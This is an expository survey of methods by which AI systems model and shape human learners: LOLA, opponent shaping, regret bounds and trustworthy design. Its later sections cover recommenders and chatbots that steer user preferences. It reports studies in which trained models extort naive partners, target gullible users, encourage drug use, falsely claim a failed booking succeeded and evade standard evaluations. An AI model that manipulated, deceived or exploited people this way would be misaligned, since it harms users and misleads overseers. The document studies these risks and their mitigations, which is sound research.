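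Committing is dangerous if the other side may have done the same. In the game of chicken, an AI that has committed to going straight gets 4 if the person can still adapt and 0 if she has also committed to going straight. If she would otherwise swerve, the AI does better by committing only when the chance that she has committed is below one half.

Two extortioners in the prisoner's dilemma do badly against each other for a similar reason. If each follows a rule that makes its own gain three times the other's, both gains must be zero, and each player averages 1 point a round. But two players who commit to tit-for-tat always cooperate and get 3 points each a round. A designer who can't rule out a committed opponent should therefore choose a commitment that does well against a copy of itself.

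### Planning through the way a person learns

A person who is still learning may be nowhere near her best response. The AI can then treat her learning rule as fixed and ask how its own policy affects what she learns. LOLA, the 2017 method by Foerster and colleagues, does this one step at a time. If the AI is player 1 and the person is player 2, it maximises the AI's payoff after her next step, which it takes to be

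Δθ² = η ∂V²/∂θ².

Here η is the size of her learning step. Her step depends on θ¹, because the direction in which she can improve depends on what the AI does. For small steps, the AI moves its parameter in proportion to

∂V¹/∂θ¹ + η (∂V¹/∂θ²)(∂²V²/∂θ¹∂θ²).

A naive learner uses only the first term. In the second, ∂V¹/∂θ² is the value to the AI of a change in her policy, and the last factor is how much the AI's policy alters the direction she learns in. (The formula leaves out a smaller effect, the way ∂V¹/∂θ² itself changes with θ¹.)

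In the cursor game, the last factor is 1/3. If η is 1, the person reaches her best reply in a single step, and the machine settles at −0.08, the point it would choose as leader. If η is 0.1, the machine accounts for only a tenth of her eventual reaction and settles at about −0.19, close to the Nash point of −0.2. If it looked twenty such steps ahead, it would settle at about −0.10.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays −1 a round and mutual defection −2.

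| Players | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

The naive player also gained from playing against LOLA, though less than LOLA did. In these runs LOLA had exact access to the other player's parameters, which no AI can have for a person. In another experiment, LOLA players estimated the parameters from the other player's moves, in a game where players collect coins and lose two points whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour. Players with exact access took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, compared with only about 60 per cent for players using estimates.

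### Learning to influence by trial and error

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, removed the need to know the other player's parameters. Their AI plays a long series of episodes with naive learners. The learners update after each episode, while the AI updates only at the end of the series. The AI sees the full history and tries to maximise its total reward, so it can discover which early moves teach its partner something useful.

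The difficulty is that a learner typically updates on a batch of *B* games played in parallel, so any one action by the AI changes the update by only about 1/*B*. The algorithm compensates by crediting each action with

(1/*B*) × (later reward in the same episode and game) + (1/*B*) × (reward from all later episodes in all *B* games),

and adding up the resulting adjustments over the whole batch. Without this, the effect on the partner's learning gets lost behind the immediate payoff.

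The trained AI extorted naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma by leading them to cooperate early in the series and exploiting them towards the end. AIs trained in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware players cooperated with each other, but a group of only learning-aware players fell into mutual defection because no player could watch another learn. Meulemans and colleagues also found that two LOLA players that looked many steps ahead both scored badly, because each was trying to extort the other. The same failure occurs between two leaders, although nobody had told these programs to commit to anything.

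Later methods need less information or handle larger settings. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to influence a second copy that was learning. The trained model saw the last round's moves and a running count of past outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive copies ended up defecting against each other, while the trained model led its partner into cooperation that it could exploit. In a stag hunt, where both players do best by coordinating, the trained model improved the result for both. Training took hundreds of epochs, with 500 rounds in each trial, so a company would have to train its model against simulated people.

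Another method, Advantage Alignment, works with more than two players and with continuous actions. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula. An action's advantage is how much better it is for a player than that player's average at that point. The AI adds to its own advantage a term proportional to

(its own past advantages, discounted and added up) × (the other player's advantage now).

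The AI favours actions that help the other player when recent play has gone well for the AI, and actions that hurt them when it has gone badly. This graded form of tit-for-tat requires an estimate of what helps the other player.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went further and used an algorithm to discover the AI's learning rule. Once trained, the rule (DUOS) uses only the AI's own payoffs and what happened in the matches it has played. It ranked first overall in a tournament against established methods, some of which had access to their opponents' policies or parameters. All the entrants were programs, so the result doesn't show how the rule would perform with people.

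### A person as an experience-weighted learner

To plan through a person's learning, the AI needs a model of how people learn. One well-known candidate is experience-weighted attraction, which Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho introduced in 1999. The person has a score for each action and tends to choose the one with the highest score. After every round, the old scores fade a little and new payoffs are added. The payoff from the action she took counts in full, and what she would have got from another action counts with a weight between 0 and 1. She learns only from the payoffs she received if that weight is 0, and resembles someone who forms beliefs about the AI if it is 1.

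An AI that knows her payoffs, her fading rate and this weight can calculate her scores from the record of play. It can then treat the scores as the state in an ordinary decision problem and plan by dividing their range into a grid and working out the best action in each cell.

In a game of chicken, a person is used to an AI that swerves, and her scores are 4 for going straight and 3 for swerving. In each round, each action's score becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times its weighted payoff, and she always picks the action with the higher score. The AI now goes straight every time. If she gives forgone payoffs a weight of 1, swerving has the higher score after seven crashes, and she swerves from then on. Going straight earns the AI more than swerving would if the game lasts at least ten rounds.

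If the weight is 0.5, she needs eleven crashes. Suppose the game lasts twelve rounds and the AI wrongly assumes a weight of 1. It expects 20 points but gets 4, and swerving throughout would have earned it 12. The AI could consider both weights and shift its belief towards the one that predicts her better, but she would go straight for the first seven rounds under either weight, so the AI would crash seven times before it could tell them apart. Real people choose less predictably, which would reveal some differences sooner but also make each observation less informative.

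The method also assumes that she keeps learning in the same way. Someone who recognises what the AI is doing could keep driving straight until it gives way. Nothing in the calculation prevents the AI from leading her to an outcome that is bad for her.

### Limiting what the person can gain

Algorithms with low swap regret keep the person from earning more than her Stackelberg value in the long run, and they require no knowledge of her.

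The protection slows learning because the algorithm keeps a separate record for each action, and each record grows more slowly than a single one would. If *k* actions share *n* rounds equally, the bound for exponential weights rises from 2√(ln *k*/*n*) to 2√(*k* ln *k*/*n*), so the AI needs *k* times as many rounds to reach the same bound. With ten actions, lowering the bound to 0.1 per round takes about 9,200 rounds, compared with about 900 for external regret.

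Modelling the person's policy as fixed also lowers the AI's payoff whenever cooperation depends on her reactions, as it does with tit-for-tat. An AI with low swap regret prevents her from exploiting its learning, but it doesn't search for a better pattern of play between them.

An AI with low policy regret tries each policy long enough to see how the person responds. Suppose it defects for ten rounds against tit-for-tat and then cooperates for ten. It scores 5 + 9 = 14 in the first block and 0 + 27 = 27 in the second, so it learns that cooperation is better. Its total of 41 is 19 points less than the 60 it would have scored by cooperating from the start. With five policies to compare, it would need five blocks, and longer ones if the person reacts slowly. The method is unsuitable if a bad trial can do permanent damage, as when a customer leaves for good after one bad offer.

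### Preparing for several kinds of people

A designer who knows roughly how people behave, but not which kind of person the AI will meet, can model several types of person. Let σᵢ(π) be the policy of type *i* when the AI follows π, and *w*ᵢ the share of people of that type. The AI can maximise its average payoff, Σ *w*ᵢV(π, σᵢ(π)), or its payoff with the worst type, minᵢ V(π, σᵢ(π)). σᵢ(π) is the same for every π if the type is naive, but changes with π if it is strategic.

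In the prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, the AI's totals against three types are as follows.

| AI's policy | Person always defects | Person plays tit-for-tat | Person best-responds to the AI's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 30 | 30 |

Tit-for-tat is within 1 point of the best policy in every column. "Always defect" has a slightly better worst case, but on average it beats tit-for-tat only if more than 94 per cent of people always defect. So the AI can do well here without knowing the exact shares.

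Training against a mixture of opponents can teach an AI to work out which kind it is facing. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) had learning agents play half of their 100-round games against other learners and half against fixed rules drawn at random, without telling them which kind of opponent they had. The agents learned to cooperate with each other without assuming anything about how the others learned. Agents ended in mutual defection if they trained only against another learner or received a description of each opponent in advance. Weis and colleagues explain that an agent with no need to infer its opponent's strategy never learns to adapt during a game, so other learners have no adaptation to influence.

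The main weakness is the list of types, which may omit an important one. A person can also imitate a type that the AI treats well, as the film fan did by skipping comedies. The share of people in each type can also depend on the AI. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, constant defection was common without chat but rare with it, so shares measured without chat would have misled the designer of an AI that chats.

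### Giving people no reason to strategise

When the AI serves people whose interests overlap with its own, the designer may be able to make naive behaviour the best choice. Cen and colleagues call this trustworthy design. Write U(*q*) for the lowest long-run payoff that a user might get by following policy *q*. Let *q*_N be her naive policy and *q*\* the one she would choose strategically. A platform is κ-trustworthy for her if

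U(*q*\*) ≤ U(*q*_N) and U(*q*_N) ≥ κ.

Under the first condition, she gains nothing by strategising. The second guarantees her a decent payoff. This rules out a platform that recommends only videos she hates, which would meet the first condition because strategising there would be pointless. Because both conditions depend on what she wants, a platform can be trustworthy for one user and not for another.

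Cen and colleagues identify three reasons people strategise. The platform may have no model that fits the user, it may lack information about something that changes, such as her mood, or its algorithm may use her data in a way that works against her. They recommend reducing what she can gain from strategising until it is no longer worth the effort, and propose two ways to do this.

One option is to offer several algorithms. The film platform failed the first condition because the user did better by skipping comedies she liked. If the platform adds a button for a horror-only feed, she can press it, click on every film she likes and earn 0.8 a round, the same as she got by skipping comedies. She then gains nothing by pretending to dislike them. The platform also earns 0.8, and its data improve because when she opens the comedy feed, she clicks on the two comedies she likes.

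The other approach is to let users say when the recommendations are wrong. If reporting takes little effort and has a visible effect, it is easier for users than sending signals through clicks. The reports also show the platform which users its models don't fit.

These proposals have been argued for but not tested in a trial, and both can fail. If pressing the horror button fills the user's main feed with horror, she will become careful about pressing it. People can also exaggerate in their feedback. The approach also offers little to a company whose profit comes at the user's expense, such as one that sets each customer's price based on what she has paid before. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that a platform may gain so much from strategic users that it has no incentive to build trust. They also leave aside how users perceive the platform, but a user who doesn't believe that the rules have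 changed will keep strategising.

### What each method still holds fixed

Each of these methods replaces one fixed assumption about people with another. An AI that commits first assumes that the person's payoffs are fixed and that she will respond to them. LOLA assumes a fixed learning rule, and an AI with a list of types assumes the list is complete. A person who finds out what the AI assumes can respond to that assumption too.

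*COLA* (2022) describes LOLA players as "arrogant" because they expect to influence their opponents without having to adapt to being influenced themselves. When two LOLA players meet, each wrongly models the other as a naive learner. *LOQA* (2024) describes COLA as an attempt to resolve this inconsistency.

Adding another level of reasoning about the opponent may not help. Foerster and colleagues tried a second-order LOLA, which assumes that its opponent uses ordinary LOLA. Against an ordinary LOLA opponent, it earned −1.17 a round and the opponent earned −1.14, while two ordinary LOLA players earned −1.04 each. The test covered one game with one step size, and the researchers expected that other methods might exploit LOLA.

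An AI that adapts quickly to each person has a similar weakness. Weis and colleagues took an agent that had learned to identify its opponent's rule and best-respond within a game, froze it, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it. When they trained two such extortioners against each other, both became more cooperative, so further adaptation helped both sides in this game.

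Lee and colleagues build some of this into training. They train an exploiter against their current rule, add that exploiter to the pool of opponents and retrain the rule, repeating the cycle six times. This prepares the rule for exploiters like those in the pool, but a person might find a different weakness.

In practice the regress may stop early, because many people don't reason far ahead. But they can copy a strategy that someone else worked out. One driver can spend weeks finding a weakness in the app and post it on a forum, and thousands of others can use it the next day.

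### Choosing a method

The table shows where each method is likely to fit best. The number of rounds includes only those played with the same person, or with a group that behaves alike.

| Method | Stakes | Number of rounds | Knowledge of the person's goals | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit a fixed model | Low, with errors easy to reverse | Any, if people react weakly | None | Low |
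| Commit first | Moderate; avoid if a clash would be costly | Few if the person can read the rule, otherwise many | Good | Moderate |
| Plan through the learning rule | Low, until tests with people support the model | Dozens, plus many more in simulation | Good, along with how she learns | Low; conflict makes exploitation likely |
| Low swap regret | Low in each round, but large in total | Thousands | None | High |
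| Low policy regret | Low enough to allow bad trials | Hundreds, if she reacts only to recent rounds | None | Moderate |
| Mixture of types | High | Few or many | Rough | Moderate or unknown |
| Trustworthy design | High for the person | Many | Partial, with choices and feedback supplying the rest | Low to moderate |

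## The risk that an AI steers the people it models

An AI that can predict how its policy will change people can also choose a policy for the changes it will cause. Learning-aware methods do this by design, and in the cursor game a machine that adjusted its own rule led people to the point that was best for the machine's objective. One way to avoid this is to have the AI model the person's policy as fixed, even when the designer knows that the policy will change.

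Suppose a news app will serve a reader for ten evenings. If it shows her articles that suit her current tastes, it earns 1 point an evening. If it instead spends the first evening getting her hooked on a celebrity feud, it earns only 0.5 points that evening, but she is easier to please afterwards and the app earns 2 points an evening.

| The app's plan | Total a fixed-human model predicts | Total the app would earn |
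|---|---|---|
| Serve her present tastes | 10 | 10 |
| Hook her on the first evening | 0.5 + 9 × 1 = 9.5 | 0.5 + 9 × 2 = 18.5 |

A planner that treats her tastes as constant underestimates what the second plan would earn, predicting 9.5, and so chooses the first. This error protects her from being steered, because a planner that models her response chooses the second plan.

Modelling a reader as fixed also spares the designer from deciding which tastes she ought to have. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls this an unenviable task, and favours giving an AI no incentive to change people's preferences over giving it an incentive to instil the right ones.

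But modeling her as fixed doesn't always protect her. A fixed reactive rule could include the fact that she clicks twice as much after an evening of the feud. An AI with that rule would still be naive, but it would choose the second plan. To rule that plan out, the model has to omit the lasting effects of what the app shows her.

### Learning to steer without a model

The main objection to deliberate naivety is that an AI can find the second plan without any model of the person. Suppose the app tries each plan on a few thousand readers, records the ten-evening totals, and then uses the higher-scoring plan more often. The totals are 10 and 18.5, and the second includes the effect of the change in the readers, so the app ends up hooking people even though nothing in its code represents their tastes.

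A fixed model of a person protects her from steering only if the AI optimises against that model. An AI that trains entirely with a frozen clone of her can't gain reward by changing her tastes, because the clone's tastes can't change. But an AI that learns from real people's responses can gain reward by changing their tastes.

Training an AI to maximize only its immediate reward can fail to prevent this, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They had an agent play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the agent's reward by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next, so constant cooperation averaged 0 points a round and constant defection averaged −0.5. An agent that maximizes only its immediate reward should defect, and ordinarily trained agents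 nearly always did.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each learner was still trained only on its present reward. The replacement step favoured learners whose earlier moves had put them in a good position.

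A company does something similar if it compares several versions of its recommender every month and keeps the one with the most clicks. Each version may optimize only for the next click, but its monthly total includes any clicks it gained by changing its users.

Cooperation also emerged without selection. In three of five runs, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time even though it put no weight on future reward. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated right after rounds in which it had already cooperated, which made cooperation look better than it was.

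In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders more than 60 per cent accurate. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. The simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw, so the experiment shows that a training method can speed up this drift, but it doesn't measure how strong the drift is in real readers.

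Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out when changing people pays. Write θ_t for the person's state of mind at time *t*, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. A recommender that adds up clicks maximises

Σ R(what happens at *t*, judged by θ_t),

so it scores each moment by whatever the person wants at that moment. They consider a simple case in which the person can change once and never change back. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes her. In the news app, those averages are 2 and 1. The theorem describes optimal policies, and a real system may never discover one.

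### Language models that learn from users' ratings

Developers can train a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model can learn from such ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each batch of conversations, they trained the chatbot on the ones with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process.

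In one setting, users talked about a temptation such as taking drugs. In another, they asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see that it had. When every simulated user rewarded bad answers, the chatbot learned within a few rounds of training to encourage the drug use and claim the booking had gone through. The largest Gemma-2 model, with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

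Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the users in the first setting susceptible. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else suitable advice. The susceptible users were easy to pick out because their background notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held without that description.

This kind of targeting is hard to catch by sampling. If the chatbot misbehaves with only 2 per cent of users, an evaluator who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The chatbot also scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

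Two fixes worked badly. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk people out of travelling, which is harder to notice.

These results are stronger evidence that a chatbot can find susceptible people than that it can change them. In the drug conversations, the chatbot gave a single reply, and the user had wanted encouragement from the start. In one other setting, which is closer to the news app, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would try it. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up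 is unrealistic, and no real users took part in any of the experiments.

### Evidence from newer systems

Meta has tested this kind of training on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to earn heart reactions, which people gave to about one message in a thousand. They then randomly assigned users of the Meta AI chatbot to three versions, each answering at least a million prompts.

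| Weight on hearts in training | Change in the rate of hearts |
|---|---|
| 0 | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7 per cent |
| 0.3 | +28 per cent |

The version with the most weight on hearts scored worst on helpfulness, and both versions trained for hearts scored somewhat lower on safety. Optimizing too hard for hearts also produced repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so a warm goodbye is an easy way to get one. This is good evidence that training on real people's reactions can teach a model to collect reactions without serving people better, though it doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed.

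*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which also covers training chatbots for public use, reports that models that predict users' ratings were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and to give none when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question. Predicted ratings are now only one of several scores used to rank possible replies.

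Current models differ widely in how often they push people. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) compares how assistants treat vulnerable and other customers. Across its five test conditions, Gemini 3.6 Flash pushed customers in 8 to 89 per cent of cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 1 to 2 per cent. A capable model therefore doesn't have to behave this way, but the comparison can't show whether any of the models learned from users' feedback to push.

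An assistant that tries to manipulate people may also fail. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much it changes what people believe and do. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, Britain and India. A study of steering needs both measurements, and it needs to follow people long enough to see whether a change lasts. None of these newer studies shows that a deployed AI learned from feedback to make lasting changes in people and then benefited from them.

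### Excluding the gains from changing a person

Farquhar and colleagues propose a path-specific objective, under which an AI pursues its goal but ignores any reward that comes through its effect on a protected part of the world, such as a person's political views. An ordinary AI scores an action by the reward it expects if the protected part develops as it would after that action. Under a path-specific objective, the AI scores the action as though the protected part developed as it would after a harmless default action.

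For the news app, *Z* is the reader's tastes, and the default is to serve them as they are. Hooking her scores 0.5 for the first evening and 1 for each of the other nine, for a total of 9.5, which is less than the 10 for serving her existing tastes. The designer may know that her clicks would double, but the app gets no credit for the increase. If she starts following the feud because her friends do, the app can still serve her new taste and score 2 an evening.

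In a small test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent had to reach an ice cream. It earned 1 point for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but a person stood in the short way, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushed the person into the river and took the short way. When the person's position was protected, the agent went the long way. When the researchers made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way.

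Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues. It slowed the drift in users' interests without noticeably reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15 per cent to training time. Some drift remained because the simulated users still became more interested in whatever they saw. Even a recommender that picked topics at random changed their interests somewhat. The method protects people only if the AI's unintended effects on them are mostly harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability and admit is hard to prove.

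The calculation also requires an estimate of how the person would have developed under the default action. Experiments alone can't provide this estimate over more than one step, so the designer has to add assumptions or use a simulation. A company that just trains on recorded clicks can't apply the method, because the clicks already include the gains that the method is supposed to leave out.

### Looking less far ahead

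A shorter horizon is easier to implement. If the news app counts only the present evening, hooking the reader earns 0.5 and serving her earns 1, so it serves her. But if it also counts the next evening, it hooks her, because 0.5 + 2 is more than 1 + 1. To choose a safe horizon, a designer would have to know how soon each kind of influence would increase the AI's total reward.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that shortening the horizon can also create an incentive to influence people. Suppose misleading headlines earn the app 1.5 points tonight but reduce the reader's trust, so that each later evening earns only 0.8. The ten-evening total is 8.7, low enough that an app maximizing that total avoids such headlines, but an app maximizing only tonight's points uses them. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce this kind of clickbait.

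A short horizon would not have helped in the drug conversations either, because the chatbot got its rating with one reply. A company that selects among versions by their monthly results also restores the longer horizon that the engineers removed.

Krueger and colleagues tried to block that route by moving each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from any changes it had made. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to nearly the level of ordinary training. It did not work well in the news simulation, where Farquhar and colleagues found that it eventually led to more drift because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

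### Putting a price on change

Designers can instead penalize an AI for changing people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) first train a network on records of what users saw and chose, to predict how their preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then score each recommendation by three sets of preferences: those the user has at the time, those she had at the start, and those she would have developed on a random feed, which stands in for having no recommender.

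They tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. Giving the three scores equal weight in training produced the recommender in the bottom row.

| Recommender | Score by preferences at the time | Score by starting preferences | Score by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks far ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks far ahead, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

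The recommender that looked far ahead earned the most engagement, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty largely corrected this. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues say that the penalty lowered engagement slightly, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30 per cent that few companies would accept without outside pressure.

Those recommenders trained with the simulated users. A company would have to train with its learned model of users, and here that worked almost as well. The penalised recommender had a true total of 15.52 across the three scores, compared with 3.36 for one without the penalty. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the worse one's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. A company that approved any recommender with an estimated total above 5 would have approved it. The researchers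 had also designed the simulation so that a recommender would benefit from changing users.

A penalty discourages steering only if it is large enough. Suppose each evening of the feud after the first is worth 0.3 by the reader's original tastes. Hooking her then scores 0.5 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.2 by those tastes, compared with 10 for serving her. If the app adds this score to its own with a weight of 1, hooking her still scores higher, 21.7 to 20. The weight has to exceed 1.25 for serving her to score higher. A larger gain from changing people requires a larger weight.

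### Teaching, coaching and rehabilitation

The numbers in the news app also fit a good reading tutor. The first lesson is hard, and the pupil enjoys it half as much as a story read aloud to her, but afterwards she can read for herself and enjoys every book twice as much. A tutor that treats her ability as fixed would read aloud for all ten evenings. Carroll, Foote and colleagues make the same point about their example of an AI that can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. The influence can look desirable if the story changes and the mathematics stays the same.

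Rehabilitation depends on changing what the patient can do. Suppose a robot supports a patient's weak arm after a stroke. If it treats her strength as fixed, it will carry most of the weight every day, because that produces the best movement that day. A therapist would reduce the support and accept some clumsy movements so that she gets stronger. A coach who wants a runner to need less encouragement next year must likewise consider how encouragement now will affect her later.

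Protecting the wrong things would block this help. If the tutor's designer included the pupil's reading ability in *Z*, the hard lesson would score 9.5 and the tutor would never give it. The designer has to protect things such as the pupil's political views and leave her reading ability open to influence. It is harder to decide whether to protect her confidence and her interest in school, since a good tutor affects both.

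An AI that doesn't model its influence on people can also do unintended harm, as the random recommender did when it changed people's interests. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that most systems that interact with people will change people's preferences whether or not anyone means them to, and that declining to model this does more harm than good. Without a forecast of how readers will change, the news app's owner can't notice a harmful change in time to prevent it.

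Krueger and colleagues add that an AI with no incentive to change people differs from one with an incentive to keep them as they are. They would usually prefer the first kind, because people also change their minds after hearing a good argument, and an AI shouldn't work against that.

A designer can therefore predict how people will change without rewarding the AI for changing them. Path-specific objectives and penalties both work this way, and both need a better model of people than a naive planner has. The same model could help a company that wanted to steer its users. Carroll, Foote and colleagues reply that such a company hardly needs the model, because it can reward its system for the outcome it wants.

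### Which changes count as good, and who decides

People who want an AI to ignore its influence and people who want it to teach could agree about the reading tutor and the celebrity feud, but they disagree about how an AI or its designer can tell such cases apart. A natural test is whether the person would endorse the change, though her answer may depend on when she is asked.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant aims to satisfy her later wishes, it has a reason to soothe her worries about her health, since she will be satisfied once they are gone. In the news app, hooking the reader is worth 18.5 if every evening is judged by her tastes at the time, and she may be sincerely glad to have been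 hooked.

Following a person's original wishes also has problems. If the man in the conspiracy example already believes the theories when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him believing them and will lead him back if he starts to doubt. Original wishes can also require a change that the person comes to hate. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that treats this ambition as fixed will urge him to become a poet and remain one, even though the life makes him miserable.

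They compare eight possible goals for an AI whose users can change, and find that each either leads to influence that people may not want or makes the AI too cautious to be much use. The most cautious goal allows the AI to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might come to have. The reading tutor would probably meet this condition. In the conspiracy example, the AI may do nothing, even for the man who already believes and wants more.

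People often deal with this by letting the person being changed choose the goal and an expert choose the method. For example, a patient asks to regain the use of her arm, and her therapist picks the exercises. But the news app's reader never asked to change, and the app's owner is badly placed to decide for her because the owner earns 8.5 points more if her later tastes are the ones that count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest that an AI's model of a person could include her wishes about how she changes. She could then say in advance that she wants to get fitter but doesn't want her politics to change. Someone would still have to decide what the AI should do if, like Alice, she later asks to withdraw the instruction.
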